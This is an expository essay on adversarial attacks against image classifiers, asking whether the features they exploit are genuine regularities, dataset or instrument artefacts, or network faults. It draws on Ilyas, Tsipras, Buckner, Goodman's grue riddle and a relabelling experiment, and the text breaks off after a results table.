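# Adversarial attacks as evidence on whether a neural network's predictive features are genuine or artefacts

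## What an adversarial attack shows about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the function's outputs match the answers supplied with them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that the network gets it wrong. Usually the change is too small for a person to notice. For example, a changed photograph of a panda still looks like a panda, but the network labels it a gibbon. In the reverse case, the change alters the right answer but the network's answer stays the same. An adversarial attack is the procedure for finding such changes.

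Computer security researchers took up adversarial attacks as a threat to spam filters and malware detectors. Scientists use them to look for patterns that no person perceives but that let a network predict well. An attack can expose such a pattern by finding small changes to the input that upset the prediction. A successful attack alone does not show whether the pattern is a regularity in the world, an artefact that an instrument or a dataset introduced, or a weakness of one trained network.

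### How a network comes to rely on a pattern

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It receives the input as numbers. For example, a picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value). Training uses a loss function, a score that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. An algorithm calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average loss on a batch of labelled examples. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Finally, the developers measure accuracy on pictures they held back from training.

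Nothing in the training procedure favours patterns that people would recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive quantity. They therefore define a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number. How furry an animal looks can be a feature, and so can a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values that nobody could describe in words.

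### Discovery and first explanations

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the earliest attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email would get it past a filter while leaving the message readable. Spammers misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of legitimate email.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images, chose a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. They succeeded with every image they tried, and coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to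 1. Random noise did far less harm. A network misclassified every adversarial handwritten digit, but still got 51% of digits right under random noise about sixteen times larger, which left them hardly readable.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's classification of a panda image by moving each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They concluded that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels and had built "a Potemkin village" that works only on naturally occurring data.

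Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to a defect in the fitted function. One possibility was overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training sample. Another was an odd decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the network's label changes. Szegedy and colleagues described low-probability "pockets" of error scattered densely among the correct answers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a rule for telling positive from negative numbers that is wrong only for rational numbers. A randomly drawn real number is almost certain to be irrational, so the rule passes any random test, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every correctly classified one. The analogy doesn't explain why training would ever produce such a rule.

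Goodfellow and colleagues thought that linearity was enough to explain adversarial examples. A linear classifier adds up weighted inputs, so a tiny push on each of $n$ inputs in the direction of its weight changes the total by an amount that grows with $n$, and many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. Tanay and Griffin replied that the ordinary total also grows with $n$, so the ratio stays constant, and they found that enlarging handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side made the problem no worse. In their account, real images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. A classifier's boundary can divide the sheet correctly but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet, leaving every image a short step from the wrong side. They attributed the strongest adversarial examples to overfitting, which they thought stricter control of the weights would prevent.

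Szegedy and colleagues found early on that adversarial examples built against one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely separate pictures. The philosopher Buckner points out that this is hard to explain by overfitting alone, in which each network merely fits the noise in its own sample. Ilyas and colleagues went further, concluding that the perturbations act on features that really do predict the label.

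Researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial examples, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to networks packing in more features than they have separate dimensions for. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli favour a geometric explanation. They report that the set of images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently classifies as "cat" extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural photographs of a class, so any image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as "cat".

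### An attack by projected gradient descent

The standard attack reverses the logic of training. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the example to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

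where $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attack may make. The subscript $\infty$ fixes how to measure it: no single input value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. Other measures are possible, such as the straight-line distance between the two images or the number of altered pixels.

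Nobody can check every image within the budget, so projected gradient descent climbs towards a high loss in small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether an increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
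4. Pull back to the limit any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, then read off the network's label.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, in steps of 2. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

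Attacks that take more steps can expose weaknesses that a single step misses. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training it on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures. A single large step, the method behind the panda, lowered its accuracy to 56.1%, seven small steps to 50.0% and twenty to 45.8%. Testing with only the single step would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by about ten points. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack might succeed where this one failed. It is somewhat reassuring that the attack kept ending at nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around the same image.

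A network that has not been hardened keeps little of its accuracy under attack. Salvatore and colleagues cite a standard network that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly without an attack and 0% under an attack with the same budget of 8.

The budget must also suit the task. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and failure to classify a grey square shows nothing about the network.

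### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use the budget to sort features. They take a problem with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and rescale each feature $f$ to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is *useful* if, for some $\rho>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \ge\ \rho .$$

The left-hand side is the average, over data of the kind the network trained on, of the label times the feature. It is positive when the feature tends to run high for one label and low for the other. A useful feature is *robust* if it still points the right way after an attacker has moved every input to the worst place the budget allows, that is, if for some $\gamma>0$

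$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ \ge\ \gamma ,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes and "inf" picks out the most damaging one. A *non-robust* feature is useful on unaltered data and fails this second condition even with $\gamma=0$. The attacker can turn its correlation with the label around.

Ilyas explained the distinction more plainly in *Malevolent Machine Learning*, an article in Communications of the ACM. A floppy ear is a robust feature because it still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. A very faint pattern that indicates the class is non-robust because small changes can hide it or turn it into a pattern typical of another class.

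Robustness and usefulness are both relative. A feature that is robust at a budget of 2 may be non-robust at 8, and one that is useful in one collection of pictures may be useless in another. Neither property depends on whether the feature is real. The definition of a useful non-robust feature also covers cases it was not meant to cover. If a non-robust, uninformative quantity is added to a robust, informative one, the sum can qualify even though all the information comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues concede this and rely on their experiments to exclude such cases.

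### Too sensitive and too invariant

The attacks so far have changed the network's answer while the correct answer stayed the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues described the opposite failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activity.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of attack using an oracle, meaning whatever settles the true label (for pictures, a panel of people). Both start from an input that the network classifies correctly and limit how much it can be changed. A sensitivity-based attack changes the network's label, on the assumption that the oracle's label stays the same. An invariance-based attack changes the oracle's label but not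 the network's. In one of the paper's examples, altering 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but networks that are too invariant still classify it as a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues' most telling case concerns a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit and asked people to read them. The network's answers matched theirs on 60% of the digits altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the network would give the same answer for every version of a digit within the limit, even though the right answer was not the same for all of them.

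Hardening a network against sensitivity-based attacks made it more vulnerable to invariance-based ones. This happens because distance in pixels is a poor guide to difference in meaning, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task. The two attacks also provide different evidence about what a network has learned. A sensitivity-based attack can reveal a feature that the network uses and the oracle ignores, but finding a feature that the oracle uses and the network has missed requires an invariance-based attack.

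### Ten thousand weak coordinates

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a model simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers, or coordinates, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean $0.02y$ and standard deviation 1.

A single coordinate is almost useless for predicting the label, because guessing from its sign succeeds only 50.8% of the time. A researcher studying one coordinate alone would need about 10,000 examples before its mean was two standard errors from zero.

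The average of all 10,000 still has mean $0.02y$, but averaging divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$, which leaves 0.01. The mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.04 against the label, the average has mean $0.02y-0.04y=-0.02y$, two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. Each coordinate has moved by only a twenty-fifth of its standard deviation, too little for anyone inspecting it to notice. Shifts of the same size in random directions would nearly cancel, and accuracy would stay at 97.7%. This is how a network can tolerate heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller targeted change.

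In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the average (rescaled to variance one) is a very useful but non-robust feature, with a usefulness of about 0.89 on unaltered data and about $-0.89$ under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues add another coordinate, which equals the label with probability 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.04 cannot flip a value of 1, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Higher accuracy on unaltered data has to come from the weak coordinates, which makes the classifier vulnerable to attack. They prove that any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data from this model has at most 19% accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from.

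Real networks also lose accuracy on unaltered pictures when they are hardened against attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared hardened networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network scores 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary network scores 99.5% on unaltered pictures. Across 41 hardened networks that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points. We would expect this loss if hardening removes useful but fragile features, but it is weak evidence on its own. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting attacks also requires a larger network, so some of the loss may come from limited capacity.

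The attack in the worked example exploited coordinates that were truly predictive, and more data would have confirmed each one. But Tsipras and colleagues built the weak coordinates into the example by assumption, and a researcher with a real dataset has no such assurance. Ten thousand faint correlations with the label "cat" might come from fur, or from the cameras and websites that supplied the cat pictures, and the calculation would be the same either way. With a limited sample, as Tsipras and colleagues note, some could even arise from noise. The attack shows that the network relies on the weak coordinates, but it does not show where they came from.

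## Deciding what would count as genuine

Suppose the 10,000 weak coordinates are measurements from photographs of cats and dogs. In one case, the slight difference in each coordinate comes from the animals' fur. In the other, one photographer photographed all the cats and another all the dogs, and the difference comes from the faint pattern of noise that each camera leaves in the image. The network receives the same numbers either way, so an attack does the same damage.

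Photographing both animals with a third camera distinguishes the two cases. If the coordinates differ between cats and dogs because of the fur, accuracy stays the same. If they differ because of the cameras, the difference disappears and accuracy falls to chance. If half differ because of the fur and half because of the cameras, the mean of the average drops from 0.02 to 0.01, one standard deviation from zero, and accuracy falls to 84.1%.

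| Source of the difference | Old cameras | Old cameras, under attack | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Half fur, half cameras | 97.7% | 2.3% | 84.1% |
| Cameras | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

More pictures from the old cameras would not help decide whether a feature is genuine. Fooling a second network would not settle the question either, because, as Tsipras and colleagues note, the attack would work on any other classifier trained on a separate sample of the same data.

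An attack may expose a genuine regularity, an artefact or a network fault. A genuine regularity holds in the system under study and would still hold if someone replaced the instrument, the dataset and the network. An artefact is just as systematic and reproducible, but it arises from the interaction of the world with an instrument, a dataset or a processing method. A network fault is a weakness of one trained network that corresponds to no pattern in the data. Retraining from a new random start should remove a particular fault, though the new network may have faults of its own. An artefact such as the cameras' noise would survive retraining but disappear with a new camera, while a genuine regularity such as the difference in fur would survive both changes.

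### Artefacts between signal and noise

Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that a feature can help to predict labels and still be an artefact. The debate over adversarial examples at first left out this possibility. Some researchers thought that networks were fitting noise. Ilyas and colleagues then showed that non-robust features help to predict the labels of ordinary pictures, but if Buckner is right, this does not establish that the features are real.

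A lens flare in a photograph is a familiar example of an artefact. It indicates where the light source is and how bright it is, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the source. Buckner gives another example from his own life. When he cycled through a particular forest in Germany, the flickering sunlight used to set off a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura there perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

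Lens flares fool hardly anyone, because people know how they arise. The Doppler shift shows what such knowledge is worth. A train's horn sounds higher as the train approaches and lower as it recedes, and a listener who knows nothing of the effect will conclude that the horn changes its note. Take a 400-hertz horn on a train moving at 30 metres per second, with sound travelling at 340. Someone beside the track hears about 439 hertz before the train passes and 368 afterwards, while a passenger hears 400 throughout. But a listener who understands the cause can use the two pitches, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the speed of sound $c$ to calculate the train's speed:

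$$v = c\,\frac{f_1-f_2}{f_1+f_2} \approx 30 \text{ metres per second}.$$

Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way. Buckner takes the example to show that an artefact can mislead people who do not know its origin but become reliable evidence for those who do.

The Gibbs overshoot is closer to what might happen inside a network, because it arises purely from the processing of a signal. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up sine waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between $-1$ and $1$, the sum of the first $N$ waves is

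$$S_N(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

Just after the jump, the sum rises too high. Its first peak lies at $x=\pi/2N$, and as $N$ grows the height of that peak approaches

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi}\frac{\sin t}{t}\,dt\approx 1.179,$$

which exceeds the true value by 0.179, or about 9% of the jump from $-1$ to $1$. With five waves the overshoot is 9.1% of the jump and peaks a tenth of the way along the flat stretch. With 125 waves it is still 8.9%, but it peaks only a 250th of the way along. Extra waves push the overshoot towards the jump and hardly lower it.

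The overshoot helps locate a jump in the signal but is a poor guide to the signal's value there. Buckner imagines two people analysing a heart's electrical signal. Someone who wants the rhythm may welcome the overshoot, because it accentuates the changes that separate the phases of a beat, but someone who reads off the voltage to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. Buckner uses the example to argue that a useful pattern in processed data need not be in the original signal, and that whether to rely on it depends on what one wants to infer.

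Buckner's remaining example illustrates the opposite error, which is to call a pattern an artefact because people cannot perceive it. Most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes, but many animals and a few people, called tetrachromats, have four. A tetrachromatic bird can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks drab to most people. These contrasts are real features of the feathers, and the success of a mating display may depend on them.

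Buckner therefore proposes sorting features in three steps. Researchers would first set aside features that do not predict reliably, which they can identify with standard tests on held-out data. They would then separate the predictive features that people can understand from those they cannot. Finally, they would divide the second group into artefacts and patterns inherent in the data that only non-human processing detects. Artefacts would remain suspect until someone explained their origin.

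The middle step needs correcting because Buckner equates "inscrutable" with "non-robust". The strokes that distinguish a handwritten 3 from a 5 are obvious to any reader, yet they are non-robust if the perturbation budget is 20 pixels. So whether a feature survives an attack doesn't show whether people can understand it. The last step is harder, and it raises the old problem of which patterns we are entitled to extend to new cases.

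### Goodman's riddle and Quine's answer

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the problem in 1955 with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses give different predictions for emeralds that nobody examines until 2050 or later. People expect those to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation.

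Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date. He added the word "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before the date and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman called a property projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones, and no rule about the form of definitions separates projectible properties from the rest. He concluded that people project "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have long used it in predictions. Buckner points out that this history may itself be arbitrary.

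Something like this riddle arises with real classifiers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions networks that learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. As long as species and snow go together in the training pictures, a rule about animals and a rule about snow fit them equally well. The rules conflict only when an animal appears against the other species' usual background. This change of conditions plays the same role as the date in Goodman's riddle and the third camera in the cats and dogs example.

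W. V. Quine answered Goodman in 1969 by appealing to evolution. Creatures that generalise badly tend to die before they reproduce, so natural selection has shaped which similarities people notice. People see green things as alike, but not grue things, because tracking green things helped their ancestors survive. This gives people some reason to trust their sense of which properties are natural.

Buckner argues that we should not distrust a property just because no human can perceive it. Natural selection could only favour sensitivity to properties that mattered to our ancestors' survival, and they did not need to see how proteins fold. Their inability to see a pattern in proteins is therefore no evidence against the pattern. Quine regarded our innate sense of similarity as a starting point. He expected mature sciences to gradually discard it and keep whichever properties served their best-confirmed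 theories. Zoologists, for example, already classify dolphins as mammals even though dolphins look like fish.

Perception can also be useful for survival without being accurate. Mistaking a boulder for a bear does a hiker little harm, but mistaking a bear for a boulder can be fatal, so selection can favour seeing bears that are not there. Quine's argument gives modest support to the features that people perceive and has almost no bearing on the rest.

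### Newer replies to Goodman

Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, distinguishes three kinds of entrenchment that might make a property projectible: entrenchment in language (Goodman's answer), in cognition (Quine's), and in the structure of the world. Scientists would like the last, but nobody can inspect that structure directly, and philosophers usually leave it to science to find out which properties qualify. That looks circular, since science relies on induction, which already requires projectible properties.

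Hatef responds by defending the reality of scientific kinds with separate philosophical arguments, but admits that this works only if those arguments do not themselves rest on induction. Hatef also points out that physicists' interests helped to form the concept of a quark, but quarks do not depend on those interests, whereas money would not exist without people's attitudes to it. If a concept's origin in human interests does not count against it, its origin in a network's training should not either.

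The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposes a geometrical criterion. He represents qualities as dimensions of a space in which similar things lie close together. A natural property must occupy a convex region of that space, meaning one that contains every point between any two of its members. In a space of colours and times, green meets this requirement, but grue does not because its region splits in two at the chosen date. "Not black" also meets it, so convexity is not enough to make a property natural. The result also depends on a space that people built to match human judgements of similarity.

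Machine learning has the same difficulty. Mollema's *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* (2024) reviews a dispute over algorithms that sort unlabelled data into groups. Tom Sterkenburg objects that such an algorithm cannot be credited with finding natural kinds, because someone must first choose how it measures distance, and that choice largely determines the groups. David Watson replies that the distance measure is part of the algorithm. Mollema holds that whether a group is a natural kind must be settled empirically and is not a property of the algorithm. The dispute also applies to adversarial attacks, since a perturbation budget is a distance that people choose. Whether a feature counts as non-robust therefore depends partly on that choice.

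Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, gives up on drawing a sharp line between natural and arbitrary categories, since nearly every category supports some predictions. One can infer an animal's diet, speed and ancestry from the fact that it is a tiger, but almost nothing about a thing from the fact that it was discovered on a Tuesday. Valero equates a category's naturalness with its degree of projectibility, which depends on how many different generalisations the category supports and how few exceptions they have. Electrons have few properties, but the generalisations about them have practically no exceptions.

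The standard objection is that this account counts too many things as natural. Jade is a name for two different minerals, and philosophers usually deny that it is a natural kind, but both minerals are hard, inedible and good for making tools. Valero can accept that jade is natural to some degree. Treating naturalness as a matter of degree also suits the mixed case in the table, where the network's feature still works with a new camera but less well. This does not explain why performance falls, so a judge still has to ask which part of the feature's success came from the cameras.

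Valero also discusses what the philosopher Manolo Martínez calls synergic kinds, whose properties predict only in combination. Martínez imagines three people in a tense love triangle. If you see one of them at a shopping mall, you learn nothing about whether the others are there, but if you see two together, you know the third is absent. Genetics may have real cases, since one gene can modify the effect of another. Someone who checks one measurement at a time might therefore be unable to detect a genuine pattern. The 10,000 weak coordinates are easier to find, because each predicts slightly on its own.

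### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was actually responding to subtle cues from his trainer. Machine learning researchers use his name for networks that succeed by using a clue that fails outside the training and test conditions. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a network that achieved superhuman scores in a pinball video game. It nudged the virtual table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. On a real machine, this nudging would soon have triggered the tilt mechanism and ended the game.

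Boge is more concerned about the opposite case, in which the horse really can do arithmetic and the spectators cannot. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem. It arises when a network relies on features that people find obscure or even incomprehensible, but that occur throughout a large, complex body of data and are very useful for prediction and discovery. Scientists would then have successful predictions but lack the concepts to understand them or to build their own theories.

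For this to happen, a network needs only what Boge calls functional concept proxies, not concepts themselves. A proxy is something in the network that plays the causal role of a concept in a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set. His evidence includes a network that generated pictures of scenes. When researchers switched off the units they had linked to trees, the trees disappeared from its pictures, so those units played the causal role of a concept of trees. But other units added greyish-violet smudges to bedrooms. Nobody who understood what a bed is would learn to associate beds with smudges, and Boge infers that the network had learned correlations among pixels. He finds similar proxies in networks trained on physics data.

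Buckner presented inscrutable features largely as an opportunity for science. Boge thinks inscrutability is a worse problem if a network has only proxies for concepts, because its explanations of a discovery might then sound like nonsense, whereas a network with real concepts could presumably explain what it had discovered.

An adversarial attack cannot distinguish a Clever Hans network, which relies on an artefact, from an Actually Smart Hans network, which relies on a genuine feature. Both rely on something that people overlook, and a small change to the input may disrupt the predictions of either. Boge's conditions do not fully separate them either, since an instrument can leave the same artefact in every item of a very large dataset. Scientists need to know whether a pattern persists when the instrument changes before they worry that they lack the concept for it.

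Boge's problem is about understanding, which is only one thing that people want from an explanation. Buckner lists several dimensions of explanatory power that philosophers of science have distinguished: insensitivity to changes in background conditions, precision, factual accuracy, integration with other theories, and how easily people can grasp the explanation. An inscrutable feature does badly on the last but may do well on all the others, and Buckner would let those strengths compensate. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, separates a "factive" dimension, which concerns how explanations relate to mind-independent reality, from a "pragmatic" one, which concerns how they relate to the people who use them. Whether a feature is genuine is a factive question, separate from the pragmatic question of whether anyone can understand it.

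### Four possible standards

People apply the standard of human perceptibility when they call a network's answer on an altered image of a panda an obvious mistake. The standard has some merit, since people know many of their own illusions and can often trace a visible pattern to its source. But the bird's plumage has a genuine pattern that people can't see, and the migraine aura is an artefact even though the experience is vivid. A defender of the standard might reply that invisible features are still riskier because nobody can confirm their origin by looking. Buckner agrees that this is partly why they make people nervous. That concern is a good reason to investigate an invisible feature, but not to reject it.

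The standard in machine learning is predictive success on held-out data. Freiesleben explains that this is too weak because a network trained in the usual way uses causes, effects and spurious correlations alike to estimate the probability of each label given the input. Held-out pictures from the same two cameras contain the same noise, so the artefact passes the test. *Experimental Artifacts and Scientific Realism*, the abstract of a philosophy talk at Washington University in St. Louis, objects more generally that scientists who try to avoid artefacts are demanding contact with reality. That demand cannot be restated as a requirement that theories fit the observations.

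Someone who cares only about fit can reply that a theory should fit every possible observation, including those from a third camera, and that a theory built on the old cameras' noise would not. This is a fair answer, but it gives up the original standard, under which success on the available data was enough. The test is now whether a theory still fits when the camera changes.

That suggests a genuine feature should be independent of the instrument and the network. This is hard to establish because nobody observes anything without some instrument, even if it is only an eye. John Locke treated colour differently from shape and number because it depends on the observer, and Immanuel Kant doubted that even those are independent of the observer. Instruments can also share a defect, such as the tendency of cameras with lenses to flare.

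But a pattern can be independent even if observing it requires instruments, as long as it survives when any particular instrument is replaced with a suitable one. The replacement must differ in the part under suspicion, because agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they have less in common. A pinhole camera, for example, is a better check on a lens flare than another camera with a similar lens. The replacement must also be sensitive enough to detect the pattern. Ordinary human eyes can't see the extra contrasts in the bird's plumage, but this isn't evidence that the contrasts are absent, and an instrument that measures reflected wavelengths could confirm them.

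The most demanding standard is causal or theoretical grounding. Buckner suggests asking what would happen if someone intervened on the feature. Medication might stop the migraine aura without changing anything in the forest. If scientists could produce particular protein folds by manipulating a feature that a network had identified, they would have strong evidence that the feature was more than an artefact.

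This standard would exclude too much as a requirement. Astronomers cannot rearrange stars, and a genuine sign need not be a cause. Measles spots are a genuine sign of measles, even though covering them with make-up doesn't cure the disease. Buckner suspects that the requirement is too strong and notes that some sciences may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds up across many situations. The standard works better as a sufficient condition, with a well-tested theory as a substitute where nobody can intervene. Doctors can connect the spots to measles by explaining how the infection produces them.

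The intervention must also act on the animal itself. An adversarial attack intervenes only on the picture, so it shows that a feature influences the network's answer but doesn't test the feature's connection to the animal.

Independence is the best standard for this question because it distinguishes features of the fur from artefacts of the cameras, which the other standards may not do. Predictive success is a minimum requirement, since a pattern that predicts nothing leaves nothing to explain. Causal or theoretical grounding is the strongest support where scientists can get it.

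### Whether "artefact" depends on purpose

One could object that no standard will settle the matter, because "artefact" is just a name for results that a researcher does not want. The WashU news article *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes how a group of scientists struggled for months to persuade reviewers that their main finding was a result and not a flaw caused by their equipment or technique. The dispute interested the anthropologist Dan-Cohen, who asked a philosophy reading group for the accepted definition of an artefact and learned that the philosophical literature had none.

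Buckner takes the objection seriously because information scientists often define artefacts as unintended or undesired effects of processing. His example is J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film, in which one fan counted 721 lens flares. Abrams wanted the flares and reportedly added some by computer, so Buckner says they are not artefacts. The heart signal seems to support the same conclusion, because the overshoot that helps one analyst could mislead another.

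But a pattern's origin does not depend on whether anybody wants the pattern. A lens flare comes from the lens, not the starship, even if the director likes it. The Gibbs overshoot is about 9% of the jump for both analysts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimental scientists sometimes use "artifact" for results that are not manifestations of the natural phenomena, a definition that does not depend on what anybody wants.

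Purpose matters in choosing which system to study. Camera noise is an artefact to someone studying cats in photographs, but it is the pattern a detective needs to identify which camera took a picture. Once researchers have agreed on the system, the origin of a pattern is a question of fact.

Whether to use an artefact also depends on the purpose. A company that will only sort pictures from the same two cameras can rely on the cameras' noise and be right 97.7% of the time. It would go wrong if it treated the noise as a fact about cats or sorted pictures from a third camera.

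## Testing whether the perturbations carry predictive information

Finding a third camera is useful only if the attack exploits a pattern in the pictures rather than a fault of one network. Researchers can check for such a pattern first, using only the data they already have. Ilyas and colleagues reasoned that if an attack works by altering features that really predict the label, a new network should be able to learn to classify ordinary pictures from those alterations alone.

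### The relabelling test

The test takes six steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on correctly labelled pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Attack each picture by projected gradient descent until the network assigns it to the target class, staying within a small perturbation budget.
4. Label the changed picture with the target class and discard the correct label.
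5. Train a fresh network, from a random start, on the relabelled pictures only.
6. Measure the fresh network's accuracy on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A clear photograph of a dog might be labelled "frog", when only a perturbation too faint to see connects it with frogs. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues limited the straight-line distance between the original and changed pictures to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If a change of that size is spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, each value changes by about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

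The experiment has two versions, which differ in how the target class is chosen. In the random-target version, every class is equally likely to be the target, whatever the picture shows. In the fixed-shift version, the target is the next class on the list, so every cat is labelled "deer", every dog "frog", and every truck, the last class on the list, "aeroplane".

The fixed shift is the stricter test because relying on robust features leads the fresh network to wrong answers. The online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment in 2019. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain the difference with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs. The feature is robust because an attacker can move it by only 0.1.

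In this example, a robust feature that anyone might be able to see is always 1 in unaltered pictures of cats and $-1$ in those of dogs. With random targets, half the pictures given each label show cats and half show dogs, so without the attack the feature would average zero for both labels. The attack raises the average to 0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and lowers it to $-0.1$ for those labelled "dog". A network that detects this small difference learns that high values mean cats. It then classifies every unaltered picture correctly, and so passes the test by using a robust feature.

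With a fixed shift, every cat picture is labelled "dog", and the attack only lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9. Pictures labelled "dog" now average 0.9 and pictures labelled "cat" average $-0.9$. A network that uses this feature learns it backwards and gets every unaltered picture wrong. To classify unaltered pictures correctly, it has to rely on features that the attack reversed.

### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

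Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. All figures below are for unaltered, correctly labelled test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
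| Attacked pictures, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |
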